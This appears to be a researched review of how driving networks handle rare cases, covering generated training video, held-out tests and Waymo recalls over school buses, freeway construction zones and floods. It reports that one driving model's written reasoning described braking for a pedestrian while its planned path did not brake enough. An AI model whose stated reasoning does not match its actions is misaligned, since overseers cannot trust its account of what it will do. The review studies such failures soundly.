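That benefit was measured on very few scenes. Liu and colleagues describe 53 test events with two runs each, but the percentages fit a total of about 18 scenes, eight of them at complex junctions. If so, the fall from 11.1 per cent to zero represents two scenes, and the rise to 5.6 per cent after adding the Waymo events represents one. Liu and colleagues attribute that rise to differences between the datasets. For example, Nvidia's recordings include 62 cases of a worker or police officer directing traffic, and the Waymo recordings include none. But if the rise is only one scene, chance would explain it equally well.

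Generated side views scored 0.748 overall, nearly as high as the 0.764 for real ones. This is surprising because the generated views often look quite different from what the side cameras recorded. In new places, the error in the left view corresponded to about 55 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Plausible side views may be good enough for training, or the network may rely mostly on the front camera in these scenes. Liu and colleagues did not include a run with blank side views, which could have distinguished between these explanations.

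### Labels that do not match the image

The label for a generated video describes what the model was supposed to show. If the layout includes a box for a cyclist but the model generates an empty road, the detector trains on a label for a cyclist who isn't in the video.

Cheng and colleagues used a vision-language model to check objects cropped from the generated videos. The model detected an object of the requested class in 90.6 per cent of generated crops and 95.4 per cent of real ones. Any misses in the real videos come from faulty labels, hidden objects or the model's own errors. The object matched its written description in 59.1 per cent of generated crops and 75.4 per cent of real ones. The test covered only crops at least 100 pixels across, so it provides little evidence about distant objects, which are harder to generate correctly.

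Zeng and colleagues regenerated the entire nuScenes validation set from its labels, then tested a detector trained on real data on the generated images. Its mAP was 24.4, compared with 36.1 on the real images. Some objects may have been missing or misplaced, while others may have been in the right place but unlike anything the detector had learned from real images.

Developers say they filter out bad clips. The filter in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* checks for visual faults but is not instructed to compare the video with the labels, so it could pass a flawless-looking video in which a requested cyclist never appears. The filter in *LTDA-Drive* is stricter because it checks whether each cyclist fits its bounding box.

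Another solution is to label the images after generating them. In *One Image is All You Need*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2026) generated roadwork scenes from single photographs and used an existing detector to draw the boxes. The boxes then describe what is in the image, but only for objects the detector recognises, and it is most likely to miss rare ones. If it misses police officers in unusual poses, for example, they will count as background in the new training data.

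The gains in the experiments above hold despite label errors in the generated data, because they were measured on real test recordings. However, these errors make generated data unsuitable as the only test of a system. A detector may be working correctly when it misses a badly drawn cyclist, and it may still miss real cyclists even if it finds every generated one.

### Implausible danger

Rare events are often dangerous because of how people react to each other, and these reactions are difficult to generate. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that Dream4Drive can't yet automatically keep inserted objects on drivable ground or prevent them from hitting other road users, so they chose scenes with a clear, straight path and moved the inserted vehicles along it. The resulting scenes contain few impossible collisions, but also little conflict between road users.

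Cosmos-Drive-Dreams keeps the recorded movements of road users when it changes the weather, so they react to each other as they really did, but they also move as they did in the original weather. A car that stopped within 20 metres on a dry road also stops within 20 metres in the snowy version. This does no harm to a network that detects lanes. But a network that plans the car's path is trained to match the recorded path, so the snowy version teaches it to drive on snow as if the road were dry.

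OpenLongTail avoids most of this problem by leaving the event and the driver's reaction unchanged, but it only works for events that someone has already recorded.

Zeng and Dong (2026) point out in their survey, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, that more realistic video does not necessarily make closed-loop driving safer. Cheng and colleagues have so far reported detection results for M⁴World and name closed-loop tests as the next step.

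### What the generator has seen and what its user requests

Video models also learn from data in which accidents and strange vehicles are rare, so they may draw them badly, just as detectors trained on such data miss them. Ren and colleagues accept this criticism of driving generators in general, but say that their own model learned first from tens of millions of videos and then from 20,000 hours of driving selected to balance weather, traffic and other conditions. Its training data, like that of a detector trained on web images, may therefore include things that a particular fleet has not recorded.

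M⁴World shows that general training is not always enough, since the tree-hauling truck required real clips. Cheng and colleagues also found a way to avoid using real clips, by replacing a bus in the first frame of a video with a cement mixer or a tree-hauling truck in an image editor. Their model then generated the other views and the following seconds. The examples look convincing, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether such videos improve a detector.

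Even a perfect generator produces only what someone requests. Ren and colleagues chose seven kinds of weather and lighting, and Dream4Drive inserts objects from the ten standard classes. Meituan added the tree-hauling truck to its training data because someone had noticed it in the recordings. Language models can vary such requests, and agents such as Mobileye's Meteor can suggest new ones based on a network's failures.

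## Tests on cases absent from the training data

Simulators and generators add only the cases someone requests, so vehicles will still meet cases missing from their training data. To study how networks handle these cases, researchers leave a type of image corruption, object or traffic situation out of the training data and then test on it. Networks trained on narrow data usually do much worse on whatever was left out. Networks pretrained on huge collections of web images and text recognise many objects missing from driving data, but they do not always drive safely around them.

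### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of one image classifier from scratch to sort objects into 16 categories. Each copy was trained on photographs with a single kind of distortion, such as blur, low contrast or noise. Each outperformed human observers on the distortion it had trained on. On other distortions, the training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes lowered accuracy.

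The clearest failure involved salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. People find the two about equally easy to see through, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. Networks trained on eight distortions at once did well on all eight, but their accuracy on the one noise left out of training was only 11 to 14 per cent, compared with more than 70 per cent for a network trained on that noise.

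A distortion that is rare in training raises test error far less than one that is absent. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which inserts isolated extreme pixels, and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of noisy training images, the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. Each noisy image had its own random pattern, so even a small share contained plenty of variation, unlike ten frames of the same stroller.

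### Augmentations that resemble the test

Developers usually keep the exact test corruptions out of training, but their augmentations can still resemble them. For example, overlaying slightly shifted copies of an image looks much like motion blur. To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used a trained network's feature vectors. Let $f(a)$ be the average change in the vector when augmentation $a$ is applied to a set of images, and $\bar f_c$ the average change for corruption $c$. The distance between the corruption and a set $A$ of sampled augmentations is

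$$d = \min_{a \in A} \lVert f(a) - \bar f_c \rVert.$$

The formula uses only the closest augmentation because a few similar training examples are often enough. Mintun and colleagues tried all 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations on a dataset of small photographs. For 12 of 15 corruptions, networks did better when their augmentations resembled the corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6 between distance and error.

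They then built a test from ten corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark, while being about equally hard for a network with standard training. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified:

| Augmentation in training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Improvement on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 and 2.0 |
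| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 and 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 and 1.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 and 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, lost nearly all of its benefit. AugMix and DeepAugment, which make more varied changes, kept more than half of theirs. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as consistently improving robustness to corruptions. The table supports this, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on which corruptions are tested. The strongest combination reduced the error by 31 points on one new corruption but by only about 2 on another. Five robust networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop on the new test, which suggests that the test is not simply harder.

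Many corruption tests for driving detectors use types of corruption that were also in the training data, so they do not test absent cases. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a lidar detector on clean frames and corrupted copies of them, then tests it on the same six types of corruption. One experiment in *RayD3D* (2026) uses the same eight camera corruptions for training and testing. Even after this training, the camera detector BEVDet kept only 55 per cent of its clean score in low light and 53 per cent when camera frames were missing. The paper's method, which uses lidar data in training to improve depth estimates, raised these figures to 62 and 60 per cent.

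Other researchers train only on clean data. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests such a detector on fog, snow, blur, low light and sensor faults, and reports that the detector's advantage over others is clearest under severe damage, such as a lidar with one working beam. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) covers 27 corruptions at five levels of severity. But these corruptions come from published lists, so developers can design for them even without training on them.

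### Objects outside the usual classes

In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 1,500 real road scenes containing 5,937 objects that block or could soon block the vehicle's path and that detectors are likely to miss. More than 90 per cent of the objects, such as dogs and strollers, fall outside the common classes. Most of the scenes (1,057) came from a Chinese dataset of a million scenes. To find them, a program grouped the lidar points into objects, then discarded background objects and any that an existing detector recognised. People then checked the remaining objects.

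Li and colleagues then tested detectors trained on three large driving datasets. They measured average recall, the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well the box fits. A detection counted even if its class was wrong. The best detector had an average recall of 12.8 per cent, compared with 40.4 per cent on its usual test data. Even under the most lenient requirement, no detector found much more than a quarter of the objects. ORE, a detector designed to label unfamiliar objects as "unknown", had an average recall of 3.4 per cent on the novel classes.

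Detectors scored somewhat lower in these tests than they would have on a random sample of unusual objects, because the program had removed objects that a detector already recognised. Average recall was only 18.5 to 34.6 per cent even for the common classes in CODA, such as cars and pedestrians.

Many of the objects probably also appeared in the training images. Most are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, which large driving datasets almost certainly contain. If annotators do not label them, training treats them as background and the detector learns to ignore them. The detectors trained on the dataset with the most labelled classes did best, which supports this explanation. Labelling these objects in existing recordings could correct the problem, but objects that appear in no recording require new data.

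The program that Li and colleagues used to find candidates did better than the trained detectors. On scenes it had not helped to select, it found 44.9 per cent of large objects, compared with 8.3 per cent for a standard detector. Its first step groups all lidar points above the ground, so it needs no examples of an object's class. But these percentages measure recall, which does not count false alarms, and a car that braked for every unexplained cluster of points would be hard to use.

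### Marking the unknown pixel by pixel

Anomaly segmentation is another way to find unfamiliar objects. A network scores each pixel or lidar point by how poorly it fits the known classes. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) covers five anomaly segmentation benchmarks for camera images and one for lidar.

One of the camera benchmarks, Fishyscapes, has a test with objects pasted into street scenes and another with real objects on the road. *OoDDINO* (2025) compares eight earlier methods on both. The oldest, from 2017, uses the network's confidence in its most likely class, and had an AP of 26.8 on pasted objects and 40.3 on real ones. The best of the eight, RPL from 2023, reached 92.5 and 70.6.

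Progress has been much faster on tests with pasted objects than on tests with real ones. One possible reason is outlier exposure, which means training with stand-ins for unknown objects. If the stand-ins are pasted into the training images, a network can learn to detect signs of pasting, which helps only on the test with pasted objects. Comparisons such as the one in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) list methods that use outlier exposure separately from those that don't.

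RPL's false alarms are also a bigger problem than one would expect from its AP. When its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of anomalous pixels on real objects, it also flags 2.5 per cent of ordinary pixels, or about 50,000 in an image of two million pixels.

Results with lidar have been much weaker. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) introduced what they believe is the first public dataset for finding road anomalies in lidar scans. According to *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), it has 72 driving sequences, some with deliberately placed objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. One baseline, which treats disagreement among several networks as a sign of an anomaly, had an average precision (AP) of 6.9 and found 17.7 per cent of the anomalous objects. To catch 95 per cent of anomalous points, it would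 have to flag 37 per cent of ordinary ones.

### Driving situations held out of training

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tested driving networks rather than detectors. They trained the networks on expert driving in a CARLA simulator town that has no roundabouts, hills or oddly angled turns, then tested them on roads with these features. Two of the methods, learning by cheating and the deep imitative model, had succeeded on almost 100 per cent of routes in an ordinary test in a second town.

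Filos and colleagues proposed training several networks and choosing a path on which they agree. Each network $k$ estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a path $y$ in scene $x$. The cautious version picks the path with the best worst-case rating:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \min_k \log q_k(y \mid x).$$

If one network rates a path highly but another considers it very unlikely, the car avoids it. The table shows the percentage of successful drives:

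| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by cheating | 0.0 | 50.0 | 8.0 |
| The same method's teacher, given exact simulator data | 2.9 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Deep imitative model | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Several networks, average rating | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Several networks, worst-case rating | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

In the second row, a network with perfect information about the scene failed almost every time, so perception was not the only problem. Using several networks helped considerably, but the best version still failed on more than half of its roundabout drives. The networks' disagreement tended to rise before a crash, so a vehicle could use it as a signal to hand over to a person.

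Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, made a more controlled comparison in the same simulator. They built 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contains a familiar situation, and the other changes a single thing at the same place, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The changes fall into 17 new types of scenario. Success rates fell by an average of 22.8 per cent across seven learned models. These are the four strongest and a rule-based driver:

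| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes |
|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based driver with exact simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The four learned models performed best when the change did not affect their path, as with roadworks in a neighbouring lane. They also performed fairly well when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unusual. On those routes, a score combining success and driving quality fell by only 7 per cent. Two of the models reacted more reliably to deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat human, than to pigs and crocodiles. This resembles the finding by Mintun and colleagues that performance depends on similarity to the training examples.

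The combined score fell by 34 per cent when the models had to steer around obstacles with an unfamiliar look or layout. It fell by 54 per cent when they had to behave in an unfamiliar way, such as stopping and waiting at a fully blocked road. In one scenario, a wall stands across the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road on it. All four models failed every time, including TransFuser++, whose lidar measured the wall. PlanT 2.0 failed at roadworks once the traffic cones were removed, apparently because it had learned to change lanes for cones rather than for a blocked lane. A better detector would not have helped, because PlanT 2.0 already receives the exact positions of objects.

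### Detectors that take words as input

The strongest counter-evidence comes from networks trained on far more than driving data. An open-vocabulary detector looks for objects that match a written description, so it has no fixed list of classes. According to *Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models* (2025), one version of the detector Grounding DINO was trained on more than 20 million images with matching text, and others use web-scale collections.

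These detectors can find objects without training on labelled examples from the test dataset. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports an AP of 41.8 on the rare categories of LVIS without training on LVIS. In *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (2024), Grounding DINO reached an AP of 48.3 on RoadObstacle21, a set of street scenes with unusual obstacles. Its AP was 76.8 with a lenient requirement for box position.

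The result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Grounding DINO scored 48.3 with the prompt "foreground objects" but 15.2 with "unexpected objects on road". It can match a description to what is visible, but whether an object is unexpected depends on what usually belongs on a road. The detector also reported gutters and drains as objects. YOLO-World, another open-vocabulary detector, scored no more than 7.2 with any of the three prompts, so training on text and images does not alone ensure good results.

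A vehicle also has to locate the object in three dimensions. *Towards Open-Vocabulary Multimodal 3D Object Detection with Attributes* (2025) treats all ten standard nuScenes classes as unseen in training and reports an 11.4 per cent improvement over earlier work, from a starting score it describes as low. *OpenAD* (2024) tested detectors on 2,000 scenes with unusual objects from five driving datasets. Open-vocabulary models did better than specialised driving detectors on new kinds of data and new classes, but worse on familiar data. *OpenAD* therefore proposes combining the two, much as FOMO-3D combined a web-trained image detector with lidar.

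### Recognising a hazard and braking for it

Broad pretraining has so far helped less with driving decisions. SimLingo builds on a vision-language model, yet its performance fell more than that of TransFuser++ and HiP-AD on the altered Fail2Drive routes. *BLUE* (2026) makes better use of language with the same base model, but raised its success rate on those routes only from 55 to 59 per cent.

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested six recent driving models built on vision-language or video models. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real recordings, directly in the path of the recording vehicle, which would have hit the object within two seconds if it had kept driving as recorded. They then compared each model's planned path with its plan for the unaltered scene. An ordinary image detector found the inserted objects in 99.3 per cent of the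 front-camera images.

Four of the six models hardly reacted to pedestrians. Showing them the pedestrian raised their share of safe plans by at most 2.1 percentage points. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 reacted more strongly, but even in its best case 62 per cent of its plans were unsafe. Its written reasoning usually included slowing or stopping because of the pedestrian, but its planned path did not include enough braking.

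Training for better scores on ordinary driving seems to have weakened these reactions. Over three training stages, the ordinary driving score of ReCogDrive, one of the four, rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8. At low speeds, the improvement from seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then 3.3. A new output module added between the first two stages may explain part of the first drop.

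Theodoridis and colleagues then used augmentation to train ReCogDrive to brake. For a third of the training data, they edited recorded scenes to put pedestrians and cars in its path and supplied a braking path as the correct answer. For another third, they put the objects beside the path, so that the network would not learn to brake at any sign of editing. The remaining third was ordinary driving. They retrained only the part of the network that outputs the path, for just 276 steps.

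The improvement from seeing the inserted object rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, and from 0.1 to 28.1 points for animals, which the edited scenes did not contain. Another test used 308 unedited images with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the car's reported speed. The share of safe plans in this test rose from 6.8 to 54.2 per cent. The ordinary driving score fell by only 0.2 points, to 86.0.

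This is good evidence that augmentation can help with objects it does not include. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that hazardous situations are endless but require far fewer behaviours, such as emergency braking. A developer could therefore train the behaviours directly and rely on pretraining to recognise when they are needed. However, the test covered only close obstacles and scored a single plan rather than continuous driving. Almost half of the plans for the unedited images were still unsafe.

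Other researchers leave the driving model unchanged and add a supervisor. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), a rule-based guard raised one model's success rate on the altered Fail2Drive routes by 10.6 points, to about 81 per cent. *AutoAgent0* (2026) uses Anthropic's Opus 5 to help check the scene and choose a recovery manoeuvre when the planned path looks unsafe. The system nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals on Fail2Drive. It also includes specially trained pedestrian and obstacle detectors, so Opus 5's general pretraining doesn't explain the whole gain. The system can only choose manoeuvres from a fixed library, and when none fits, the car sometimes stops and stays there.

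### Absent from which data?

The animals in the ReCogDrive experiment were missing from the edited scenes, but the underlying vision-language model had almost certainly been trained on pictures of animals. The same is true of most objects in open-vocabulary tests. Dogs, for example, can be absent from a fleet's labelled data but appear in millions of web images. These results therefore show that knowledge from one dataset can fill gaps in another. They do not contradict the argument that training data cannot determine how a network treats cases missing from all of that data.

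A car that reliably brakes for dogs is safer wherever it learned to recognise them. The source matters when a developer wants to conclude that the car will also handle other objects missing from its driving data, because success with dogs is little evidence about objects that are also missing from the web images used for pretraining. Gerstenecker and colleagues allow pretrained models on Fail2Drive because they consider it impractical to trace everything such models have seen.

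Geirhos and colleagues controlled all of their networks' training data, so they knew it did not contain the omitted noise. Accuracy on images with that noise fell almost to chance. Their networks were small and old by current standards, and noise that strong is rare on the road. But no test of a large pretrained model gives the same certainty about what was missing from the training data.

### Once a case is in the test

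A test is also no longer fully held out once developers use its results to revise their system. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a library of written driving skills to existing models. With the model BridgeDrive, success on the altered Fail2Drive routes rose from 75 to 94 per cent, but the team had already used records of earlier Fail2Drive runs to revise the skills and the rules for combining them. These revisions adapted the system to the test, although the driving model's weights did not change. On Longest6, a set of routes the team kept out of this process, another model's driving score still rose from 25 to 52 out of 100, so some of the improvement carried over to other routes.

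The rule-based driver in Fail2Drive succeeded on 95.3 per cent of the altered routes because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover their new scenarios. They did this to show that the routes could be solved, but the result also shows how much easier a scenario is to handle once someone has described it.

Keeping the test secret would prevent this kind of adaptation, but it would still include only scenarios its designers had thought of. Suppose a system passes all 17 types of scenario in a secret version of Fail2Drive, and treat those types as a random sample of everything the designers might have included. At 95 per cent confidence, the system could still fail on up to 16 per cent of the other types they might have chosen. The result puts no limit on the failure rate for types they would never have thought of. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that testing can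 never fully resolve the long tail.

Searching recordings can find cases that nobody had listed. The program behind CODA searched for solid objects that a detector did not recognise, with no prior description of them. Annotators had to label some of these objects "misc" because they were so odd. The program could only find objects that had already appeared in front of a recording car and returned enough lidar points to form a cluster.

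## Evidence from vehicles in service

Robotaxis in service can encounter situations that test designers did not think to stage. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, and the best independent comparison found that they crash much less often per mile than human drivers. However, the cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed construction zones, even after software updates meant to prevent this.

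### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals (flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side). The Austin school district can count violations because it put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles between 19 August 2025, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

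A video from Atlanta prompted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, to open its investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo stopped for a bus on 22 September, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm.

Waymo's engineers identified a cause that month, and the company installed new software on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it assured the Austin district that updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November that five of the 19 passes had happened since that assurance (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). In one, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. These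 five passes do not show that the completed update failed, because some vehicles may still have had the old software. But on 1 December, after the update was complete, a Waymo passed another bus, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists the November update as the remedy, so the recall brought no new software.

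In early December the district also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The company later called this a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" in a statement quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. The total reached 24 by mid-January, and a later School Transportation News column, *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses*, put it at 25.

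On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether Waymo's software update had adequately fixed the school bus problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the update failed.

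### Did the update help?

The Austin counts give a rough comparison of the periods before and after the update:

| Period | Passes | Weeks | Passes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | 12.6 | 1.5 |
| 17 November 2025 to 14 January 2026 | 5 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| The later period, less three weeks of holidays | 5 | 5.3 | 0.9 |

The weekly rate fell by 60 per cent, but school buses do not run over Thanksgiving and Christmas. If the holidays took up three of the later weeks, the fall was nearer 40 per cent. A fall of that size could easily be luck, because even if the rate per school week had not changed, there would be about a one in four chance of five or fewer of the 24 passes happening in the later period.

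The months since January are better evidence of improvement. Austin's public count rose by only one, and Waymo says it received its last citation no later than March. If both figures are complete, the rate in Austin has fallen far below that of autumn 2025.

NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the update may be consistent with this. The update came about 13 weeks after the start of the 2025 school year, and the query came about 51 weeks after the update. If NHTSA's count covers both periods, the weekly rate could have dropped by two thirds and most incidents would still have come after the update. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

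The federal count also probably includes many incidents that the public has not heard about. Only six of the 25 passes in Austin's count came after the update, far from a majority. The rest must come from elsewhere, perhaps from Waymo's own reports or from cities whose buses have no cameras. In those cities, a lack of citations is weak evidence that no passes occurred, because a police officer or a bystander with a phone has to be there to witness one.

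Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of school buses the cars encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025), but neither NHTSA nor Waymo has published an answer. Waymo has said only that its fleet has thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). The weekly counts understate the improvement in Austin if encounters there increased over the winter, and overstate it if they decreased.

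### Comparing robotaxis with other drivers

Waymo said in December 2025 that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. Its critics have calculated that the cars are worse. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated-vehicle safety for about 30 years, divided 24 school-bus passes by a fleet of about 200 cars to get 12 per cent, compared with roughly 1 per cent for human-driven cars. The column in School Transportation News assumed just over 100 Waymos and calculated that they passed buses 65 times as often per vehicle as human-driven cars.

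Both calculations exaggerate the difference because they count vehicles instead of encounters. NHTSA's figures from October 2025, about 2,000 vehicles and two million miles a week, imply around 1,000 miles per vehicle per week, about four times what a typical private car covers. Adjusting for mileage alone would reduce Koopman's ratio from 12 to about 3 and the column's from 65 to about 16. Many cars registered in greater Austin also never meet one of the district's buses, which makes human drivers look better than they are.

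The public data suggest that Waymo's cars did worse than human drivers in autumn 2025, but don't prove it. They provide even less evidence about 2026, because Waymo has not published the comparison behind its own claim.

### Prediction, priority or recognition?

Extra training examples can help if a network fails to recognise a bus or wrongly predicts what the bus will do, but they may do little if the system recognises the bus and another part of the software still makes the car go.

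The recall report mostly describes the second problem. Waymo's software has features to keep its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a version that predicts what other road users intend to do in a new way. Cars with this version sometimes stopped for a school bus, concluded that they were in its way, and drove on to clear its path. A later update changed the priorities so that staying stopped comes first.

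By this account, a change to prediction exposed a fault in an existing feature. This fits the argument that two networks can agree on the data their developers check and still differ in a particular situation. A new prediction method could have been better on average and still have caused a new error at school buses. The report does not state whether either change involved retraining a network, so the case does not show whether re-balancing played any part in causing or fixing the problem.

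Waymo's explanation also doesn't cover every case. Koopman points out that in many of the videos, the cars never visibly stopped or slowed. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the 19 Austin passes had another cause or had not yet been linked to the fault. Atlanta's schools counted nine passes from May 2025 onwards, according to Blad. If any of them happened before the August release, the new prediction method cannot have caused them.

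The four-hour session with the district's buses suggests that Waymo also saw recognition as part of the problem, because recordings of more light patterns would not help a car that had detected the flashing lights and driven on anyway. Seven buses in a parking lot could add some variety in lights and bodywork, but little in traffic, weather or children's behaviour. Waymo has not said whether it used the recordings for training, testing or both.

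The data probably does not lack school buses in general. Even at 2,000 encounters a week, the fleet would have recorded about 100,000 in a year, although many of those buses may not have been loading children. The data could still lack examples of a narrower case, such as a particular arrangement of lights seen from a side street.

### A wrong answer from a person

At least part of the failure on 12 January 2026 was human. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo approached a stopped school bus from the opposite direction, in clear weather and daylight, and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant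 answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo set off again. The Waymo initially did better than they did because it stopped. But its need to ask suggests that it was unsure whether the bus's signals were active, even in good conditions and nearly two months after the update. Better recognition might have made the question unnecessary. Requiring the car to stay stopped whenever it was unsure would also have prevented the pass, without new training data.

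Referring uncertain cases to a person is a sensible precaution when a network may not have learned how to handle a situation. Filos and colleagues suggested using disagreement between networks to identify these cases. The Austin incident shows that this precaution can also fail, and any claim about the complete system would have to include its failure rate.

### Construction zones, floods and gates

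On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a freeway lane and into active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the report on the recall that followed, the cars may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

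Waymo suspended freeway driving in May and sent new software to its driverless vehicles between 16 and 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made the cars slow down if they might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway service in stages, starting with Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

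On 5 November, three more Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The department cited "recurring incursions" despite corrective action (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). In a second incident, a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. The company has since stopped driving on freeways in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

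Failing to recognise a closed ramp is plausibly a data problem, because closures differ in their signs, cones and layout, and each variant may appear only a few times in the recordings. Ranking a construction zone below another hazard is a matter of design. Waymo was aware of construction zones, which were among the scenes its researchers searched for when they built the WOD-E2E dataset in 2025. It had also prepared for freeway driving by varying the behaviour of its car, other road users and the surroundings in synthetic scenarios, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. This preparation did not prevent these failures, though it may have prevented many others.

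The flooding recall is more clearly about design. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car had already detected the water, so more pictures of floods would not have helped with that. They might have helped it judge the depth, but the surface often hides how deep the water is, so stopping is safer than relying on a better estimate.

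On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This first remedy, which also involved no training, removed the situation from the operational design domain while Waymo worked on a permanent solution.

An earlier recall concerned chains and gates across the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. It attributes them to how the cars detected the objects or responded to them. Of these cases, this one looks most like a rare-object problem, because a chain is thin, returns few lidar points and may be missing from most recordings. But the report does not separate chains the software missed from chains it detected and treated as harmless, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the data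 and how much from the design.

A collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows a different limit. According to NHTSA, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, and a Waymo hit the child, who had minor injuries. No amount of training on examples of children could have let the car's own sensors detect the child before the child came into view. A careful driver would slow down because of the school, the crossing guard and the parked cars. Federal investigators will have to determine whether the Waymo had slowed enough.

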